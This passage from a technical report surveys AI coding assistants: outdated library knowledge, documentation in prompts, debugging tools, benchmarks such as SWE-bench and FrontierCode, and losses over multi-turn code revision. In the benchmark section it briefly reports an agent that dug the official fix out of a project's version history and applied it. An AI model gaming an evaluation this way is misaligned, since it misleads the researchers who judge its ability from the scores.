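Inventing functions that don't exist, a mistake for which early assistants were notorious, has declined the most. Choosing the wrong real function has declined much less, and GPT-5.5 now makes that mistake more often than it invents functions. The remaining mistakes can be harder for programmers to notice, since a call to an invented function usually fails at once and a call to a real one may not.

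Some answers in the "real but not intended" column may not be mistakes. The scoring accepts only the function in the record, but libraries often offer two functions that do the same job. In Misra and colleagues' own test, some solutions passed without calling the expected function.

Anachronistic function names were rare for every model. When the models failed, they tended to use common functions that were wrong for the task but exist in nearly all versions, so Cipollone and colleagues don't attribute the low rate to an awareness of versions.

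By contrast, when the models had to list every parameter of a function whose parameters had changed, typically 6 to 14 percent of those they listed belonged to another version of the library. The share was far lower in ordinary code, about 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5 on PyTorch, because a call usually needs only a few parameters and the models mostly wrote the ones they recalled well.

The three libraries are all for numerical work in Python, but the same widening gap appeared in a smaller check on Django, Transformers and aiohttp, which serve other purposes. Some of the project code may have been in the models' training data. That would normally inflate the scores, so it is unlikely to have created the gap.

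### Supplying the documentation

When a model's knowledge of a library is out of date, the obvious remedy is to add the documentation to the prompt. How much this helps depends on which part of the documentation is included and whether the function appeared in the model's training data.

The gain of 10 to 20 points that Cipollone and colleagues measured came from a description that hid the function's name, which helps only if the model has already learned the name and needs a reminder of which one fits. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, studied the opposite case, functions that the model did not know how to use. They collected functions that 21 Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023, wrote programs with a gap where such a function belonged, and kept only the programs that the model failed to complete in three attempts out of three without help. They then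 supplied different parts of the documentation. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model:

| What the model received about the function | Programs completed correctly |
|---|---|
| An explanation of its behaviour | 3.2% |
| Its name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Its source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

An explanation alone was almost useless, presumably because the model had no name to connect it to. Examples were the most useful single item for all six models in the study. However, an example shows one way to call a function, not which old ways have stopped working. Adding the list of parameters raised success from 61.2 to 71.4 percent for functions that had changed, and by less than a point for new ones.

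Jain and colleagues reached a different ranking with StarCoder2-3B. Giving the model only a function's name and arguments raised the share of valid calls from 42 to 87 percent. The full documentation raised it only to 89 percent and was thirteen times as long. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues checked only whether the arguments fitted the function, while Liu and colleagues ran the whole program.

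#### When the documentation contradicts the model

Documentation for a changed function conflicts with what the model learned. In the April 2026 study by Ashik and colleagues, 75 percent of examples used the change when the model had a brief note, and 93 percent did when it had the full documentation. Of the examples that used the change, 43 percent ran with the note and 66 percent with the documentation. About a third of all examples therefore used the change and ran when the model had only the note, compared with about three fifths when it had the documentation.

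Models had more trouble with changes to existing functions than with removals and additions. With full documentation, 58 percent of the examples for modified functions ran. In 43 percent of the remaining failures to adopt such a change, the model called the right function but ignored the changes to its parameters. GPT-4o mini's code for modified functions ran less often with the full documentation (70 percent) than with the note (78 percent).

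In another case, GPT-4o mini received a request for an example of `numpy.unique_values`, a function added to NumPy in 2024, along with the function's documentation. The model instead called the older `numpy.unique` and named a variable `unique_values`. The code runs and prints a sensible result, but it doesn't show how to use the function the programmer asked about.

The share of code that ran rose to about 74 percent when the models were told to reason first and then check their code against the documentation. The check helped mainly with modified and added functions.

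Ashik and colleagues deliberately chose models with training cutoffs before December 2023, so that none could have been trained on the changes. The study shows that a model can fail to follow documentation in its prompt, but it does not measure how often models from late 2026 do so.

#### When retrieval finds the wrong page

In these tests, the researchers gave the model the right page, but in practice a tool has to find it among thousands. When Liu and colleagues replaced the correct documentation with the five best matches from an automatic search, success fell from 71.4 to 51.0 percent. Failed searches caused only part of the drop, since on the 960 programs where the search found the right function, success was still 6.4 points lower than with the right documentation alone. The search may have returned only part of what the model needed, or the other results may have distracted it.

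A wrong documentation page can harm a model's answer when the model would have called the function correctly without it. Jain and colleagues gave GPT-4o one page per question from a search that found the right page half the time. The share of valid calls rose from 39 to 48 percent for rare functions but fell from 94 to 55 percent for common ones.

Retrieving documentation only when needed recovered the loss. The model first wrote the call without help. The tool then fetched documentation if the function was not in the provider's list of functions or if the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. GPT-4o received documentation for 3 percent of the common functions and 51 percent of the rare ones, and its share of valid calls reached 94 percent for common functions and 55 percent for rare ones.

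This method misses recent changes to the parameters or behaviour of real functions that the model remembers well, because calls to them pass both checks. Further training can teach a model to use documentation better, but it does not remove the need for documentation. When Liu and colleagues trained their model on tasks with other new functions, its success on unfamiliar ones rose from 71 to as much as 85 percent with the documentation, but stayed below 3 percent without it.

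### Whether agents look things up

A coding agent can open the installed library, read its source code and run a trial call. Recalled knowledge would matter little if agents always did this, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents look up a function only when the model detects a gap in its knowledge. Even inside an agent, the model writes many library calls in a single pass, and a familiar call that still runs does not reveal a gap.

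The argument is strongest for outdated calls that still run but do something slightly different. It does not cover calls that fail, because an agent that runs its code gets the error message. Misra and colleagues measured how much the error message helps by showing each model the error from one visible test and letting it try again. GPT-4.1 went from 48.5 to 63.4 percent on the hidden tests, and GPT-4.1 mini from 44 to 68 percent.

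Cipollone and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would look things up unprompted. They gave it a web-search tool and 16,444 questions about PyTorch, each of which stated the version, and it never used the tool. However, the instructions described the model as a code completion assistant and told it to output only the missing text, which it could reasonably have taken as a request not to search.

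Misra and colleagues tested coding assistants that had internet access and could run commands. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48.8 percent of the problems, the same as the model alone. With GPT-4.1, the assistants Goose and Cline solved about 55 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the model alone. Access to information raised scores by between zero and seven percentage points, less than GPT-4.1 gained from a single error message.

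Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It presents a benchmark of 242 programming problems in four languages, each of which a mature library makes much easier. The agents had the library installed but no internet connection, so they could only look things up in the installed copy. When the prompt gave minimal guidance, GPT-5.6 Luna never touched the library in 24 percent of its attempts, and in another 24 percent it only listed the library or printed its version. Agents that looked further tended to "verify the API they remember".

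This partly supports the argument. The agent looked inside the library about half the time, which is more than tests of older systems would suggest. But an agent that checks only the functions it remembers will catch a wrong parameter but miss a better function it never learned about. The programs fit this explanation. Three agents using the production libraries passed about as many tests as they did without a library, and their code was much longer than the experts' solutions, partly because they rewrote features the library already offered. Orlanski and colleagues found that a more demanding prompt mainly made GPT-5.6 Luna use the library more, while more reasoning effort mainly made its programs more correct.

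The problems in that benchmark were solvable without a library, and most of the libraries are well known, so failing to look things up reduced the agents' correctness only slightly. The effect would probably be larger with a private or very new library. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test closer to that case. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, packaged documentation matching the framework's version as a "skill", a bundle of instructions that an agent can open when it judges them relevant. The agent never opened it in 56 percent of the cases.

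Vercel then put a compressed version of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a text file that is always part of the agent's context. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, agents with the file succeeded in every case, while those with the skill succeeded in at most 79 percent. Vercel was testing its own framework on its own set of tasks, so the perfect score may not carry over to other projects. The file's advantage fits the other evidence, because the model doesn't have to notice that it needs the documentation. However, a project may use dozens of libraries, and their complete manuals would crowd out the code. For libraries left out of the file, a programmer can tell the agent to read the installed version before using it.

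## Finding and fixing errors

About a quarter of the messages in Tang and colleagues' chat logs report a failure, so debugging is one of the main jobs programmers give language models. Models do it well when they can run the program and see the result. When they have only an error message, they often have to guess, because it shows the line where the program stopped and the mistake may be somewhere else.

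### Symptoms, root causes and fixes

A symptom is what somebody notices, such as an error message, a wrong number or a blank page. One developer in the logs wrote "table doesn't update until I refresh". The root cause is the defect that produces the symptom, in this case perhaps a missing line of code that should redraw the table after new data arrives. A fix removes the root cause. Some changes remove only the symptom, and on the screen they can look the same as a fix.

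A root cause can produce several symptoms, and these can appear far from the cause. If a program misreads a price list in the morning and crashes while printing an invoice in the evening, the error message refers to the invoice code.

Programmers usually debug in five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure, which means finding inputs that make it happen on demand.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
3. Test the hypothesis, for example by printing a value just before the crash.
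4. Change the code.
5. Confirm that the failure no longer happens and that everything else still works.

People skip steps, most often the third, which makes the change in step 4 a guess. Skipping the first step weakens the last one, because the failure's absence after the change proves very little if nobody could trigger it before.

### "firstBatch.items is not iterable"

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, studied ChatGPT conversations, shared by developers on GitHub, in which the model apparently apologised for a mistake. In one, a developer ran ChatGPT's code and reported the error "firstBatch.items is not iterable". ChatGPT apologised and proposed to "add a check to ensure that the items property exists" and is an array (a list).

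In JavaScript, a value is iterable if a loop can go through it one element at a time. The loop expected a list and got something else, most likely nothing at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that the program adds up a shop's orders, which it fetches in batches from another company's server:

```
let total = 0;
for (const item of firstBatch.items) {
  total += item.price;
}
```

With the check added, it looks like this:

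```
let total = 0;
if (Array.isArray(firstBatch.items)) {
  for (const item of firstBatch.items) {
    total += item.price;
  }
}
```

The error message will not come back. Whether the program works now depends on why `items` was missing.

The server may leave `items` out whenever a batch is empty. If so, the original code didn't handle empty batches, a total of zero is correct, and the check is a proper fix. Tufano and colleagues seem to read the conversation in roughly this way, since they classify it under missing edge cases.

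But suppose the other company had renamed `items` to `results` the night before. The batch is full of orders, but the program looks for them under the old name, finds nothing and skips the loop. It reports sales of zero every day, without an error, until somebody compares the total with the bank account. Before the change to the code, a single run would have exposed the fault. The fix is to read `results`, and preferably to stop with a clear message if the expected list is missing.

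The error message is identical in both cases. Printing `firstBatch` just before the loop would settle the matter in a few seconds, because the output would contain either an empty batch or a long list under a new name. A model's chance of getting that far depends on its context and its tools:

| Step | With only the pasted error | With the project's files | With the ability to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
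| Reproduce | Suggests inputs to try | Finds the code involved and writes a script that should trigger the failure | Runs the script and gets the error |
| Form a hypothesis | Lists common causes of the message | Shortens the list by reading where the batch comes from | Can look at the real value first |
| Test it | Tells the programmer what to print | Compares the code with any saved sample of the data | Prints `firstBatch` |
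| Change the code | Offers a general-purpose check | Edits the right place and any other code that reads the batch | The same, and can undo an edit that doesn't help |
| Confirm | Has to wait for the programmer | Writes a test for the programmer to run | Reruns the failing case and the test suite |

An assistant that answers a bare error message with an edit has skipped the third step. A programmer can restore it by asking what to print to tell the likely causes apart. Being able to run code doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent working from saved sample data in the old format would never see this failure, and many agents, for good reason, have no access to a company's live systems.

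The developers in Tang and colleagues' logs mostly left the diagnosis to the assistant. The logs have no comparison group of developers who debugged similar faults alone, so they can't show whether relying on the assistant makes debugging better or worse.

### Real bug reports as a test

SWE-bench is the best-known measure of how well models fix faults. Each task contains the code of an open-source Python project as it stood before a particular repair, along with the bug report or request that prompted the repair, which the model then has to write. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) describes the grading in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked. One group of tests fails on the old code and must pass after the repair. Another group passes on the old code and must still pass, which catches regressions. The grader first restores the original test files,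 so a model gains nothing by editing them.

SWE-bench Verified no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 80 tasks make up about a sixth of the benchmark. Solutions had also leaked into training data. OpenAI now recommends a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

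Solutions can also leak during the test. In an early run by Magnuson and colleagues, an agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix, and applied it. The researchers then deleted the history from every copy of the code.

Newer benchmarks use larger tasks and stricter grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27 by the company behind the coding agent Devin, asks whether the maintainers of a project could accept the change. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. Compared with version 1.1 of the benchmark, the reference solutions change 67 percent more files, and scores fell for every model:

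| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The drop is about ten points for the two strongest models and about twenty for the others, so larger tasks spread the models out.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids leaked solutions by licensing private code from companies. Its tasks involve work such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. The best result in September was 38.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. The benchmark made 640 runs across eight combinations of model and tool, so if the runs were evenly divided, the best combination succeeded in 31 of 80. There were only ten tasks, and replacing one or two of them could have changed the score considerably.

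Which model ranks first depends on the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

FrontierCode and Real-SWE both include work other than repairs, so neither measures debugging alone. But they do show that the 80 percent figure from early 2026 was partly due to small, familiar tasks. A patch that passes such tests may also still be incorrect.

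### Giving a model a debugger

A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line so that a person can read the value of every variable and then move forward one line at a time. It is the classic tool for testing a hypothesis about a bug. Instead of using a debugger, coding agents mostly add print statements, run the program from a shell (a tool that executes typed commands) and read the output.

In *debug-gym* (2025), researchers gave models access to pdb, the standard Python debugger, and tested them on three benchmarks. Even the strongest models of the time were "far from being proficient debuggers". The researchers suspected that training data contains too few records of people debugging step by step. Programmers publish their finished code but rarely their debugging sessions.

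Magnuson and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in November 2026. One agent had a shell, and the other had the Python debugger pdb and a restricted way of running Python scripts, but they were otherwise the same. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified three times with each of two open models. The researchers later added an agent with both tools.

| Tools | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
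|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger only | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Both | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with a debugger made the agents perform worse, and adding a debugger to the shell made almost no difference. These scores aren't directly comparable with leaderboard results. The agents could read and run the failing tests, so the first step of debugging was already done for them.

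The agents could still have been good at different faults, in which case it would pay to run one of each. To find out, Magnuson and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of two runs solves a task. If the shell agent solved it in *b* of its three runs and the debugger agent in *d* of its three, the chance for a mixed pair is

1 − (3 − b)(3 − d) / 9

There are nine ways to pair a shell run with a debugger run, and both runs fail in bd of them. With b = 2 and d = 1, both fail in two of the nine pairs, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 7/9. Averaged over all tasks, a mixed pair solved 60.3 percent with Nemotron and 60.0 percent with GPT-OSS, while two shell runs solved 62.7 and 64.7 percent. A programmer with time for two attempts would have done better using the shell both times.

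A single run can easily, and misleadingly, suggest that a debugger helps. In a pilot by Magnuson and colleagues, which ran each agent once, Nemotron scored 57.0 percent with the debugger and 55.6 percent with the shell. They raise the same doubt about an earlier system, InspectCoder, whose developers reported 33 tasks that only their debugger-equipped agent had solved, based on one run of each agent.

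In the pilot, the debugger agent also tended to edit files without looking at any values, run the failing tests, and edit again until its budget ran out, a habit familiar from human beginners. Locking the editing tool until the agent had used the debugger at least once reduced this behavior.

Debuggers may still help models despite these results. The two models probably had far more training with shells than with debuggers, and other researchers have found that training a model with a debugger, or giving the debugger to a separate specialised agent, improves repairs. The tasks may also be too easy to need a debugger, since only 22 of the 500 official repairs touch three or more files. For now, an agent that can run the program and print values seems to have most of what it needs.

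### The PHP flaws

In benchmarks, models start from a bug report. Finding serious faults in mature code without one is harder. The best-known case of 2026 concerns PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 percent of websites.

On October 21, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the causes. If a request reached its memory limit while PHP was still preparing internal data, PHP could leave that data incomplete and later treat it as valid. In the other flaw, a fatal error at certain points could leave PHP holding a reference to memory from an earlier request, which a later request might then use.

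A PHP developer had already found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The work stalled and restarted for months.

In the summer of 2026, the security firm Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP, in which its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). On August 11 they reported that an outsider could run code through the memory-limit problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently some weeks later, using both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

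This is strong evidence that models can help experts find important faults. Several teams found the same root cause within weeks, and the models established that the fault was exploitable, which people had failed to do in 2024. It is harder to say how much of this success was due to the models. Calif used only models that anyone could buy, and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. It also warned that no model can find all bugs "with simple prompts", at least for now. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an earlier scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos had not raised the alarm, and that the fault first received serious attention with Calif's report.

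The flaws were quicker to find than to fix. The repair took ten weeks from the first report, even though it was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation. It was also incomplete. A month later PHP's maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists the incomplete repair among them. People had worked on every patch, so the episode is better evidence of how hard the root cause was to remove than of the quality of model-written repairs.

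False alarms are another problem. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation links the surge in reports to AI-assisted research, though it doesn't say how many of the bad ones came from models. The team now uses AI to check reports and group those with the same root cause, and a person makes the final decision on each.

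### Repairs that miss the cause

The conversations that Tufano and colleagues studied include more ordinary failures. In one, a developer wanted to restore stress markers in a text, symbols such as a backtick that show which syllable of a word to stress. ChatGPT's code treated the marker as punctuation and split stressed words into several pieces, so the later part of the program could no longer determine where the marker belonged.

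The developer reported the bad output, and ChatGPT adjusted the spacing. Over further exchanges it also adjusted how the program handled punctuation and matched words. These fixes addressed visible faults in the output, but the program kept failing because none of them changed the step that split the words, which was the root cause.

Something similar happened to a developer who was extracting information from photographed receipts. ChatGPT kept extending one search pattern to cover each new layout of receipt line. The pattern relied on assumptions about which fields would be present and in what order, and the later extensions caused new errors. In both conversations, the developer supplied one bad example at a time, and the model fixed that example. Asking the model to explain why all the failures so far had occurred might have worked better, but neither developer tried it.

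In the third case, ChatGPT called a function, `getElement`, that does not exist for objects of type `Exprs::Tuple`. After the developer reported the error, ChatGPT acknowledged it and proposed several replacements, which led to more errors about missing names. Its explanations stayed confident throughout, but a few exchanges later it returned to a version with the original problem.

Here the error message ruled out one name but didn't include the right one, so the model could only keep guessing. A list of the functions that exist for `Exprs::Tuple` would probably have ended the conversation at once.

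Tufano and colleagues searched for conversations that contained apologies, so the three cases illustrate how repairs go wrong but not how often. The cases are at least as old as the study, and the models behind them were probably older still. The receipt and stress-marker cases would be a fair test for a current agent, which could at least run its own code on more than one example.

### Repeated attempts

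Developers regularly run into failed repairs. In Tang and colleagues' logs, 1.06 percent of messages in sessions of up to three messages reported that an earlier repair had not worked, compared with 4.21 percent in longer sessions. Some of the difference is inevitable, because short sessions leave little room to report that a repair failed.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured what happens when a model keeps trying. They gave 18 models the short Python problems of HumanEval, an old and easy benchmark. When a solution failed, the model received the feedback and tried again, up to five times after the first answer. They then fitted a curve to the results:

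E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved by the first answer, E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t on the problems still unsolved, and λ is the rate of decay. For Qwen2.5-Coder, E₀ is 76 percent and λ is 0.46, so the curve gives an effectiveness of 48 percent for the first repair attempt, 30 percent for the second and 19 percent for the third. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a similar E₀ of 74 percent, but its λ is 1.33, so its effectiveness falls to about 20 percent on the first repair attempt and 5 percent on the second.

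Adnan and Kuhn also use the curve to calculate when a given share of the original effectiveness, θ percent, is gone:

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

In one study, most models lost between 60 and 80 percent of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 80 percent after 1.2 attempts and Qwen2.5-Coder after 3.5, rounded up to 2 and 4 in the study. Older studies reviewed there show a similar pattern. In one, a system allowed up to 20 attempts gained only 2.4 percent from the last 15.

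A curve of success rate by attempt can fall even if the conversation has no effect on the model's performance, because the easy problems are solved first, leaving a harder set for each later attempt. Starting the curve with the first answer, which is not a repair, makes the fall look steeper.

The study is also dated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in it, solved every problem within two attempts, so there was no decay curve to fit. Newer models would do the same, so the study's decay rates don't apply to them. It is not known whether they decline in a similar way on problems that are hard for them.

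### Starting afresh

Adnan and Kuhn also tested a remedy. Each model still had six attempts in total, but partway through, the researchers deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original problem again. They tried restarting when the curve had fallen by 50 percent and when it had fallen by 80 percent.

| Model | One conversation | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
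| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The table shows six of the nine models. The first four, and the three not shown, improved with both restart times, while Codestral and Devstral improved only with the later one. The gains range from 16 problems out of 164 for Llama to one for Devstral, which could easily be luck. The difficulty of the remaining problems doesn't easily explain the larger gains, because it was the same with and without a restart. Some of the decay therefore comes from the conversation. When a model's failed attempts are still in the conversation, it seems to keep producing variations on them.

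Experiments by Magnuson and colleagues, which used real bug reports and newer models, support restarting from another direction. GPT-OSS-120B with a shell solved 56.7 percent of the tasks in one run. The chance of at least one success was 64.7 percent in two independent runs and 68.8 percent in three. The model solved only 44.8 percent of the tasks in all three runs. Success therefore depended on the run for roughly a quarter of the tasks, so a failed session is weak evidence that the model can't do the job.

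Those figures count a task as solved if any run passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with three different patches also needs a way to tell which, if any, works, ideally the reproduction of the bug from the first step of debugging. Without one, more attempts mostly mean more code to read.

A restart also loses more information in a real project than on HumanEval, because it discards whatever an hour of debugging has ruled out. It makes sense to undo the failed edits first, then open the new session with the steps that reproduce the failure, the exact error message, and a short list of causes that tests have ruled out. In a case like `getElement`, a restart would probably just produce different invented names.

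## Revising code over many exchanges

Few programmers get what they want from a single request. More often they ask for a first version, look at what it does, say what to change, and repeat. In this kind of iteration, they specify the program by correcting successive versions of it, instead of writing down everything it must do before a person or a model writes the code.

Iteration suits tasks whose requirements become clear only when someone sees a result. Suppose a club wants a chart of its members' ages, and the programmer asks for ten-year groups. The club's secretary notices that the group from 10 to 19 mixes adults with children, who need a parent's consent to compete, so the groups need a boundary at 18. The second version has the boundary, but its total is three short because three members never gave a date of birth, so the chart also needs a bar for "unknown". Nobody had written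 down either requirement, but the secretary found both by looking at the chart. Iteration works less well for something like a tax calculation, where the rules exist in advance and a wrong result looks much like a right one.

Tang and colleagues describe conversations in code editors as "progressive specification". About a quarter of the messages in their logs ask for changes to existing code, and a third of all messages are 50 characters or fewer. One developer wrote only "sans tiret", French for "without a dash", which can be understood only by looking at the version on the screen.

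By the end of such a conversation, the requirements are scattered. For the club's chart, one is in the first message, another in the second, and a third perhaps only in the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the model has to separate accepted decisions from abandoned ones before each new step.

### How earlier work gets lost

Tufano and colleagues describe a developer who was building a program in F#. After a first version, the developer asked ChatGPT to add "a Yield method that sets all the values to reasonable defaults", which it did correctly. The developer then asked it to cover more data types. ChatGPT extended the code but deleted the Yield methods, and the developer replied that they were missing.

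A chat assistant that answers with a complete new version of the code must reproduce everything that should remain, and it can leave out methods that the latest request didn't mention. If no other code uses the missing part yet, the program still runs and the loss is easy to overlook. Tufano and colleagues found 50 cases of missing or incomplete features, which they often attribute to the model losing track of requirements over several exchanges.

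A wrong assumption from early in a conversation can also persist after the user corrects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains that the model settles an ambiguity in the first request and starts building on that reading. When the correction arrives a few messages later, the plan, the choice of files and the half-finished code still follow the old reading. In the club's case, the first version might have stored each member's ten-year age group instead of the exact age. A boundary at 18 then requires changing what the program stores, but the quickest patch is a special case in the chart.

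Such patches accumulate, and so does duplicated code. Tufano and colleagues found 26 cases of duplicated or unneeded code, and half of the 20 people they interviewed mentioned the problem. In one conversation, the assistant wrote a second `PromptDescriptorViewer` component instead of reusing the existing one. Duplicates make later changes riskier because a correction to one copy leaves the other unchanged.

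### The odds over twenty exchanges

Each exchange can break something that worked, or weaken the program's security. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an exchange leaves everything earlier intact with probability p. The chance that nothing has broken after n exchanges is then

P(n) = pⁿ

If each exchange independently has a 0.98 probability of losing nothing, the probability of losing nothing over twenty exchanges is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About one conversation in three would therefore lose something, even though each step looked safe.

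| Chance that one exchange breaks nothing | After 5 exchanges | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The formula assumes that exchanges are independent and equally risky. The risk may grow with the program, because there is more to break, and the chance of survival would then be lower than calculated. Risk also differs between projects. If half of all projects never broke and the other half had p = 0.96, the average p would still be 0.98, but about 72 percent of projects would survive twenty exchanges, because all the failures would occur in the risky half.

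Tests raise p. If a test suite runs after every exchange and catches three out of four breakages, and someone repairs those at once, only 0.5 percent of exchanges leave damage behind. The chance of getting through 20 exchanges with no lasting damage is then 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90. But a suite catches breakages only in the behavior it tests. A short test that called a Yield method would have failed as soon as the methods disappeared.

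### Requirements all at once or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether receiving requirements gradually harms the result. They took 600 tasks with complete instructions, including short Python functions, and cut each instruction into pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the version in pieces, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers follow one at a time. Fifteen models received the tasks in three forms:

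- the original instruction
- all the pieces in one message, as a list
- a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message

These are some of the scores for writing Python functions:

| Model | Original instruction | List of pieces | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
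| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

Across all six kinds of task, models scored on average 39 percent lower in conversation than with the original instruction. Models given the list scored about 95 percent as high as with the original, so splitting up the instructions lost little information. By the end of a conversation, a model had the same facts as one given the list but used them much less well.

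Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. A model's best runs were only 16 percent worse than when it received the full instruction at once, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to offer a complete answer too early, guess at missing details, and keep building on that answer even after later messages contradicted it. They also gave less weight to requirements from the middle of a conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

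All 15 models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is thinner. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat still did worse in conversations than on single messages. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests dialogues where the model uses tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on the second follow-up. However, the grader did not receive the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests, so the grading may account for some of the drop. Neither test involved revising code.

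Training can apparently close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back their answers while information was missing, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on Laban and colleagues' test sets. But each new piece in those tests only adds information, while real requirements also change. One developer in Tang and colleagues' logs asked to return to a library that the project had abandoned, and a model that has learned to wait for missing information can still mishandle a request like that.

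### Assistants that draw out the context

An assistant could try to draw out the requirements instead of waiting for them. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, 2026) tried mild versions of this idea with computer science students who built a web application in teams over four months. All the students used a chat assistant based on GPT-4 and had to choose a purpose for each conversation, such as debugging. For some teams, the tool added that purpose and a description of the project to the model's instructions. For others, it suggested follow-up questions and better prompts. A control group used the assistant without any additions.

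The additions made little difference to how the 64 students in the analysis worked, and students in every group wrote 3.1 to 3.6 messages per conversation. Students who received suggestions rated the assistant most helpful, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in the control group and 3.5 for those whose tool added context. These ratings are uncertain because 47 students answered the first monthly survey and only 13 answered the last. There was no sign of better code either. Students eventually changed 74 percent of the generated code they had added to their projects, and the share was highest in the group with suggestions.

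Wittig and colleagues read 135 conversations and found that only 39 percent kept to the purpose the student had chosen. The others usually departed from it by the second message, right after the first answer. This fits the idea that people find out what they want by seeing a result. It may also explain the low ratings for added context, because the tool kept supplying a purpose that the student had dropped.

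### One codebase over many steps

Several benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents on a series of requests that change the same codebase. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) contains 280 chains of 20 requests, made from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check all the requests so far, but the agent never receives the results.

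| Model | All tests pass at the end | Every request succeeded and nothing broke on the way | A working test broke at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

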